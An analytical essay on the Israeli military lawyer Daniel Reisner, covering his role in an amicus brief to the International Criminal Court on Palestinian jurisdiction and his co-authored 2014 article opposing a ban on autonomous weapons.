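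Bob asked whether this would protect Israel from the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and other grave crimes. Reisner did not promise that it would, but said compliance put Israel in "a much better position than if we had been following the rules less". He argued that Israel had a mechanism for enforcing the rules and investigating breaches, while the other side had a policy of breaking them and rewarded those who did.

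This argument has a legal basis. The ICC is supposed to step in only where a state is unwilling or unable to investigate and prosecute genuinely, so a credible national investigation can keep a case out of the court. That defence depends on the quality of the investigations, and in 2001 Reisner had told Amnesty International that armies do not investigate in warfare. The army's practice may have changed in the following 15 years, but a court would look at what investigators did in each case and whether they were free to examine the people who set the policy.

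Reisner thought it would be unconscionable for the court to act against Israel alone. He suspected that it might compromise by prosecuting Israeli soldiers and Hamas fighters together. He had heard people on the left defend that idea, but he rejected it too.

Reisner saw little logic in which weapons states had banned, apart from biological and chemical weapons. Yet he did not want Israel to campaign openly for new rules, because he expected other states to use any Israeli proposal against Israel. In 2009 he had spoken with some pride of Israeli lawyers pushing international law forward. By 2016 he seems to have thought that Israel could change the law only through its conduct, if at all.

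### The brief to the International Criminal Court

From about 2018 Reisner held a leading post in the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists (IJL), where he became deputy president. IJL credits him with submitting a complaint to the ICC and an amicus brief (a submission from someone who is not a party to the case), but gives no details of the complaint.

Israel has not joined the ICC, but Article 12 of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, still allows the court to try Israelis for crimes committed on the territory of a member state. Palestine became a member on 1 April 2015. The court's jurisdiction over Israelis for acts in Gaza and the West Bank therefore depended on whether Palestine counted as a state and whether those areas counted as its territory for this purpose.

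In December 2019 the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, concluded that there were grounds for an investigation, and the next month she asked the judges to confirm which territory it could cover. More than forty governments, scholars and organisations asked to comment, according to IJL (2020). Reisner, Dov Jacobs and Joshua Kern signed the brief that IJL submitted on 16 March.

The three lawyers argued first that Palestine was not a state. The UN General Assembly had made it a "non-member observer State" in 2012, and the UN secretary-general accepted its accession to the Rome Statute on that basis. In their view, the Assembly's vote was political and the secretary-general's acceptance was merely administrative. They pointed out that 24 of the 138 governments that voted for the resolution did not recognise Palestine. They also argued that no state had held undisputed sovereignty over the West Bank,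 Gaza or East Jerusalem since Ottoman rule ended in 1918.

Their next argument relied on the Oslo agreements, including the one Reisner had helped draft in 1995. Under that agreement, Palestinian authorities have no criminal jurisdiction over Israelis. They argued that the ICC exercises only the powers its members delegate to it, so Palestine could not give the court a power to try Israelis that Palestine itself did not have.

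Bensouda answered that the agreements restricted what the Palestinian authorities could enforce but did not remove the underlying jurisdiction that a state can delegate. States often accept limits of this kind, for example when they let a foreign army try its own soldiers. The brief's reply was, "This is an authority problem, not an enforcement problem." An ordinary state has full powers before it signs some of them away, whereas the Palestinian Authority had none until the Oslo agreements created it. The disagreement is over whether Palestinian jurisdiction comes from the agreements, in which case their limits define it, or belongs to the Palestinians independently, in which case Oslo only restricted its use.

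The brief also cited Reisner's firsthand account of the phrase "single territorial unit", which the Oslo agreements apply to the West Bank and Gaza and which Bensouda had relied on. Reisner said the phrase was there mainly to calm the PLO's fear that Israel would cut Gaza off from the West Bank. He said it was never meant to draw borders and that both sides expected to depart from it in a final agreement.

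His evidence deserves somewhat less weight because he also signed the brief as an advocate. The phrase dates from September 1993, but according to his biographies he began serving on the peace delegations in 1994, so he probably had more first-hand knowledge of its reuse in 1995 than of its origin. The text supports him on borders, which the 1995 agreement leaves to later talks. But a state can exist without settled borders, and according to the brief, Israel's 1948 declaration of independence mentioned no specific borders.

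Finally, the lawyers argued that even if Palestine was a member of the court, it could not refer events from before it joined. That would have excluded the Gaza war of summer 2014 unless the prosecutor obtained separate authorisation.

### How the court ruled

On 5 February 2021, the judges ruled that Palestine was a member of the court and, by two votes to one, that the court's jurisdiction covered Gaza and the West Bank, including East Jerusalem (ICC 2021). They avoided deciding whether Palestine was a state under general international law. The majority held that "State" in Article 12 means a state that has joined the Rome Statute, and that judges have no power to review whether a member should have been allowed to join. They reasoned that it would be contradictory to let Palestine join and then deny it the effects of membership. They added that the seven member states disputing Palestine's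 statehood had stayed silent when it joined.

This defeated the brief's arguments on statehood and territory. The judges declined to decide the argument about the Oslo agreements, citing the brief in a footnote among others that made the same point. They considered the agreements irrelevant to whether an investigation could begin, and said interested states could raise them later, once there was a case against particular people. They also said they were not settling any border. The dissenting judge, Péter Kovács, was closer to Reisner's position. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *The ICC Israel Palestine decision* (2021), he would not have extended jurisdiction automatically to East Jerusalem or Area C, the part of the West Bank where Israel kept control under the Oslo agreements.

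### After October 7

The question returned after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and Israel's war in Gaza. In May 2024 Bensouda's successor, Karim Khan, applied for warrants against Netanyahu and the defence minister, Yoav Gallant. IJL filed a second brief on 6 August 2024, repeating the argument that Palestinians could not delegate a power over Israelis that Oslo had never given them, and adding that the new war required a new investigation. Jacobs and Kern again helped write it, now with the association's chief executive, Hila Kugler Ramot. Reisner was not named as an author, so the brief is evidence of his association's position more than of his own, although he had signed the same Oslo argument in 2020.

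Other organisations told the judges the opposite. The International Commission of Jurists' *Palestine/Israel* (2024) argued that the Oslo agreements did not bar the court from trying Israelis for crimes on Palestinian territory. Human Rights Watch (2024), writing with other groups, called the agreements irrelevant to the warrants. It cited a recent opinion in which the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, found that the occupied Palestinian territory "constitutes a single territorial unit". Reisner had tried to limit that phrase to its purpose in the negotiations. The UN court also applied it to East Jerusalem, which the Oslo formula had left out.

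The ICC issued the warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant on 21 November 2024, together with one for Hamas's military commander, Mohammed Deif. The court had acted against both sides, as Reisner had thought it might, though against leaders and not ordinary soldiers. The warrants show the limits of his claim that compliance left Israel better placed than it would otherwise have been, but they do not refute it. The accusations included starvation as a deliberate policy, which Netanyahu called "ridiculous", and careful legal advice on individual air strikes does not address that accusation. In August 2026 Opinio Juris' *When Will the OTP Seek to Confirm the Charges* (2026) complained that prosecutors still showed no sign of seeking to confirm the charges, the next step towards a trial. It argued that doing so was probably the only way to rebut the claim that the warrants lacked evidence.

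Reisner's own part in the public debate over the war is harder to trace. His firm's profile lists talks with titles such as "Israel at War – The October 7th effect", several about keeping businesses running. The American Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists (AAJLJ, 2026) praised his "principled advocacy on behalf of Israel" after the attack but quoted none of it.

### Death

Reisner died in 2026. In a letter of 15 July, the AAJLJ mourned him as a mentor to generations of lawyers and said its board members had met him on visits to Israel over ten years. Neither the letter nor Rubinstein's tribute gives the date of his death. Rubinstein writes that Reisner's family surrounded him during a "difficult final period" and that relatives, law partners, a client and an army colleague spoke at his funeral.

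## How Reisner came to write on autonomous weapons, and what the article argues

Kenneth Anderson of American University and Matthew Waxman of Columbia University wrote a 2012 article on autonomous weapons, *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*. They developed it into an essay, *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, published in April 2013. Reisner joined them for the next version, *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which appeared in a journal of the US Naval War College in 2014.

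The article came out of a two-day workshop at the Naval War College in February 2014. In *Naval War College workshop mulls law & autonomous weapons/robot warriors*, the law professor Amann (2014) counted about four dozen participants from universities, the Red Cross and five armed forces, including Israel's. Anderson and Waxman (2014) announced the article in *Readings*, a post on the national-security site Lawfare, writing that they had "teamed up with our good friend Daniel Reisner". They mentioned taking part in the workshop but did not say whether Reisner attended, how the three had met or who wrote which parts.

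The three were still revising the article that summer. They discuss a UN meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, which Wareham (2014), the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, dates to 13–16 May, and cite web pages they visited on 29 July. Reisner's reasons for taking part have to be inferred. He had spent years advising commanders on attacks and now represented defence companies, so he knew both the likely users and the likely makers of such weapons.

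The three describe the article in its first footnote as an expansion of the 2013 essay, and they reuse many of the essay's passages. But the essay was mainly advice to the US government, and the article addresses all states. Anderson and Waxman had called any treaty on these weapons misguided, even one that only regulated them. In the article, they and Reisner accepted that states would probably need some international instrument eventually. The three also added a third test for whether a weapon is unlawful in itself, a much fuller treatment of precautions in attack, a discussion of machines whose reasoning nobody can follow, and the three-tier proposal. The essay already contained parts of that proposal, such as early legal review and a manual written by experts, but it did not give industry a separate tier.

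Another change concerns weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to examine whether new weapons are legal. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol. In 2013 Anderson and Waxman thought it very likely that the United States accepted the duty as customary law. In a 2014 footnote, they and Reisner wrote that neither country appeared to have taken an official position on every part of Article 36, though both had long reviewed their weapons in a similar way. They thought it "prudent" to say so because they included former national security officials of both countries. A second footnote makes a similar reservation about precautions in attack. Reisner's background is most visible in these footnotes, although Waxman, who had worked at the State and Defense Departments, also had reason to be careful.

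### Definition and degrees of automation

ICRC (2014), a report on a Red Cross meeting of 21 states and 13 independent experts, noted that there was no internationally agreed definition of autonomous weapons. Anderson and colleagues borrow theirs from a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, which defines them as weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A landmine loosely "selects" its victim, since it explodes under whoever steps on it. Anderson and colleagues exclude mines by reading "select" as choosing among possible targets, which takes sensors and some form of computation.

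They then treat automation as a continuum. An armed robot might recognise an enemy weapon and alert a soldier, who decides whether to fire. A more automated version attacks unless the soldier vetoes it. A later one might fire on its own but need permission when the expected civilian harm is above a set level. Eventually humans have almost no role, though no single step made the weapon autonomous.

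In 2014 the systems closest to fully autonomous weapons were defensive. The American Patriot and Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome shoot down missiles or rockets while an operator watches and can override the system. No weapon could judge whether a person was a civilian, or estimate civilian harm while choosing targets. The three expected full autonomy to remain rare and to come first where combat was too fast for people. They expected much of the technology to come from civilian industry, and thought that people who trusted driverless cars would one day want similar machines in war.

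### Why the three opposed a ban

Human Rights Watch opened the public campaign against autonomous weapons in November 2012 with its report *Losing Humanity*, which called for a treaty banning their development, production and use. The proposed ban included weapons with a human supervisor who had no meaningful power to intervene.

Anderson and colleagues reply that the proposed definitions leave many cases unresolved. If a treaty forbids machines from making lethal decisions, it is unclear whether a machine may attack a tank with a crew inside. Engineers who can build a weapon with a human override can probably reprogram it to work without one. How closely people supervise a weapon also depends on training, staffing and the speed of combat, so two identical machines could differ in autonomy without an outside observer noticing. States could therefore evade a ban easily, and those that didn't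 join would gain an advantage over those that complied.

The problem of inspection is real, but it weakens the authors' own proposal too. An inspector who cannot tell whether a human supervises a weapon will also struggle to tell whether its owner has tested it honestly or left its off switch working. There is a precedent for an early ban, since states prohibited blinding lasers in 1995 before any army had deployed them. The three authors mention that ban in a footnote and point out that it covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently. That distinction is fair, because a treaty can name the purpose of a blinding laser, whereas designers can add autonomy to almost any weapon.

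Reisner's complaint in 2016 about the randomness of weapons bans fits this scepticism, although Bob does not report that he mentioned autonomous weapons.

The authors also thought that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. Human Rights Watch had objected that machines lack the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from killing. The three answered that much of the law of armed conflict exists to contain other emotions, especially fear, anger and vengeance, and that a machine with no life to protect need not shoot first. They added that speed can make attacks more accurate, because civilians have less time to wander into the target area after an attacker has identified the target. Their example was Libya in 2011, where NATO's piloted aircraft reportedly were too slow and could not stay long enough to hit moving vehicles in towns, so the allies asked the United States for drones. But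 human pilots controlled those drones remotely, so the example is better evidence for faster aircraft that can stay longer than for autonomy, and in 2014 the humanitarian benefit was still a forecast.

In April 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked states to stop testing, producing, acquiring and using autonomous weapons until they had agreed on an international framework. The three reply that the law of armed conflict already provides one, and that starting formal treaty talks too early locks states into rigid positions. Yet they write of a "probably short-lived" opportunity to make rules before armies field the weapons in large numbers. States may well miss it if they wait for their practices to converge.

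### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

The central legal argument separates a weapon that is unlawful in itself from the unlawful use of a lawful one. Schmitt (2013), replying to *Losing Humanity*, had accused Human Rights Watch of blurring the two. Anderson and colleagues give three tests for the weapon itself:

- It must not be indiscriminate by nature, meaning that soldiers cannot aim it at a lawful target even in the uses for which it was designed.
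- It must not by nature cause unnecessary suffering to combatants, as a shell filled with glass would, because X-rays cannot find the fragments.
- Its harmful effects must not be beyond control, as the spread of a virus is.

Autonomy alone does not make a weapon fail any of these tests. An autonomous weapon with reliable enough information can strike a particular target, and its warhead wounds in the same way whoever fires it. The third test is harder for the authors to answer, because a machine that learns or calculates probabilities may act in ways that nobody predicted. They respond that the rule concerns uncontrolled effects, not an uncontrolled weapon. This is convincing for a missile, whose blast is confined to the place where it lands. It is less convincing for a machine that roams for days and picks one target after another, since its choices largely determine its effects.

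Each use of a lawful weapon must still satisfy distinction, proportionality and precautions, and the setting matters most in meeting these requirements. Over the open ocean, an autonomous fighter aircraft would need little ability to recognise civilians because there would hardly be any. The same is true of submarine warfare, tank battles in empty deserts and defence against missiles at sea. The three concede that in a city, where fighters and civilians mix, distinction would be very difficult for a machine, and that nobody knew whether a machine could ever judge proportionality.

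Anderson and Waxman had explained in 2013 that to make that judgement, the machine would have to estimate the civilian harm and the military advantage, compare them, and hold its fire if the harm exceeded some fixed standard. Programmers would need to attach values to people and objects and decide how certain the machine must be before it shoots. Early designers could avoid the problem with a cruder rule, such as forbidding the weapon to fire without permission if it detects any person within a set distance of the target.

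No army had an agreed standard to give the programmers. Reisner knew this from the 2002 exercise, and he complained to Bob that the rule was vague and left experts on different sides talking past each other. This vagueness is a problem for the article, which relies on existing law. The three point out that many military lawyers doubt whether soldiers can apply the test either, but a soldier can weigh a case as it arises and explain the decision later, while someone has to set a machine's threshold in advance, for cases nobody has seen. Anderson and Waxman saw an advantage in this, because a value judgement written into code can be examined more closely than one in a soldier's head.

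### Precautions and the commander's responsibility

According to Amann, participants at the Newport workshop discussed whether the duty to take precautions rules out full autonomy. Anderson and colleagues argue that it does not, because commanders take most precautions while planning an operation, when they choose the weapons, study the area and write the rules of engagement. Even a soldier who can see the target often knows too little about the wider operation to revise the plan. An autonomous weapon would probably still have to be able to break off an attack where feasible, and the authors admit that precautions might be the hardest rule for a machine to follow when civilians are present.

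The legal duties thus rest largely with the commander who deploys the weapon, as Reisner had also held when he was an army lawyer. The commander must consider whether civilians are likely to be there, what the weapon can and cannot do, and what the attack should achieve. A writer in Just Security agrees and adds that a commander may not use an autonomous weapon if another feasible weapon would do less civilian harm for a similar advantage, and must use it if it would do less harm than the alternatives.

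Human Rights Watch feared that nobody would be held responsible for a machine's crimes. The commander's duty partly answers this objection, because someone who knowingly sends an unsuitable weapon into a crowded town is responsible for the result. It does not cover a careful commander whose weapon fails in a way that neither its operators nor its designers foresaw. The three accept that people may be unable to predict a complex system or even reconstruct its decision afterwards, but they argue that soldiers already use equipment whose inner workings they do not understand, and that a general grasp of its limits is enough. In 2013 Anderson and Waxman had gone further, arguing that holding states and armies responsible matters more than prosecuting individuals, and that it would be wrong to give up a safer weapon just to have a person to blame. Their approach may mean fewer deaths, but the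 families of those killed may have nobody to put on trial.

### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the provision on weapons review, proposed that states require "meaningful human control" over lethal decisions. The idea became a major theme of the UN meeting in May 2014. Anderson and colleagues reject it as a first principle. They want the rules to be "scrupulously neutral" between humans and machines, and to judge both by how well they comply with the law and limit harm.

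This position is more strictly neutral than the American directive from which they took their definition. In the passage Amann quotes, the directive requires designers to leave the people in charge of a weapon with "appropriate levels" of judgement about when to use force. The article's argument also relies on a commander to assess the setting, take precautions and bear responsibility, so some human control remains even if nobody approves each shot. The practical disagreement with the campaigners is therefore partly about when that control must be exercised, and whether a decision made hours before an attack is enough.

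Some opponents hold that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. Anderson and Waxman admitted in 2013 that this argument is difficult to address because it rests on a principle that people either accept or do not. They did not accept it, and predicted that experience with driverless cars and robot surgery would change people's views. The 2014 article argues from the premise that the law's purpose is to reduce harm, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks the law should also protect a person's dignity.

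### The three tiers

The first tier is an international instrument. At a minimum, it would confirm that the law of armed conflict governs autonomous weapons, that they are not unlawful in themselves and that states must review them. It could also list what commanders need to know before using one, and set design standards such as a human override, a self-disabling mechanism or minimum sensor quality. The instrument might be a new treaty, a protocol to an existing one, or a manual. The authors lean towards a manual similar to the *Tallinn Manual*, in which experts convened by a NATO-linked centre set out how international law applies to cyber warfare, but with more direct involvement by states. They want states to compare practices informally, then write down the results.

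In the second tier, each country would make its own rules on the same questions, keeping sensitive details secret but publishing its general policy, as the United States did with its directive. In the abstract, Anderson and colleagues describe this tier as developing weapons-review practices suited to particular weapons and battlefields, with discussion between states.

The third tier consists of the companies that build the weapons and the armed forces that use them. Companies need to know what they may build, and armies need operating procedures and rules of engagement. Lawyers should work with the engineers from the start, because a design becomes expensive to change once a government has paid for it. Their task is to turn legal duties into requirements that engineers can test. For distinction, a lawyer might ask how often the system mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle, at what range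 and in what weather, and then limit its use to conditions in which it performs well enough. The Red Cross meeting had found no standard methods for such tests. This tier is close to Reisner's work in private practice, where he acted between defence companies and their regulator, but there is no evidence that he wrote this part of the article.

Many delegations and experts at a UN meeting thought national reviews were unlikely to provide robust control, according to *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, a report by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The proposal has no outside body that could reject a review, and secrecy would hide most of the evidence. Publishing policies and sharing test methods would help, but would not stop a state from writing a permissive review.

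### Weapons and regulation since 2014

Anderson and Waxman returned to the subject without Reisner in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (2017), where they wrote that machines that judge whether someone is a civilian were still theoretical.

The war in Ukraine has since brought more autonomy to the battlefield. Some drones there can keep following a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. In 2013 Anderson and Waxman had already suggested that designers might respond to jamming by letting a robot rely on its own programming. The American directive still classes these drones as semi-autonomous if the pilot chose the target. Progress has been slower on land. Liran Antebi, an Israeli expert, said in Ynet's *Bots over boots* that autonomous tools go ahead of soldiers and support them but "still do not fully replace human beings".

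States have adopted two of the three minimum points of the first tier, though not in binding form. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the UN talks take place, endorsed eleven guiding principles. These affirm that the law of armed conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states must determine whether a new weapon is lawful. The parties did not adopt the remaining point, that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves. In 2023 they gave their experts until 2026 to draft the elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. Austria wanted to go faster, and its ambassador spoke of the urgency of moving from discussion to negotiations, according to IGF's *The Need for Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), the transcript of an internet-governance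 forum.

The campaigners have also changed their demands. The opinion essay *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* describes a retreat from a total ban to a ban on offensive weapons, and then to a requirement of meaningful human control. At a 2025 panel covered in Digital Watch's *Pre 10*, a speaker from Stop Killer Robots called for a ban on autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict. Reisner and his co-authors would have largely agreed with this aim, since they thought existing law already prohibited using such weapons, but they would have disagreed about the need for a new treaty and about who should decide which weapons cannot comply.

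Progress on the other two tiers is uneven. The United States reissued its directive in 2023 and kept the requirement of appropriate human judgement, so the article's main example of a published national policy has lasted. Companies and armies have made less public about what they do during design. At the 2025 panel, Anja Kaspersen of IEEE, the engineers' professional association, still warned of complex problems with reliability, procurement and the commander's intent.
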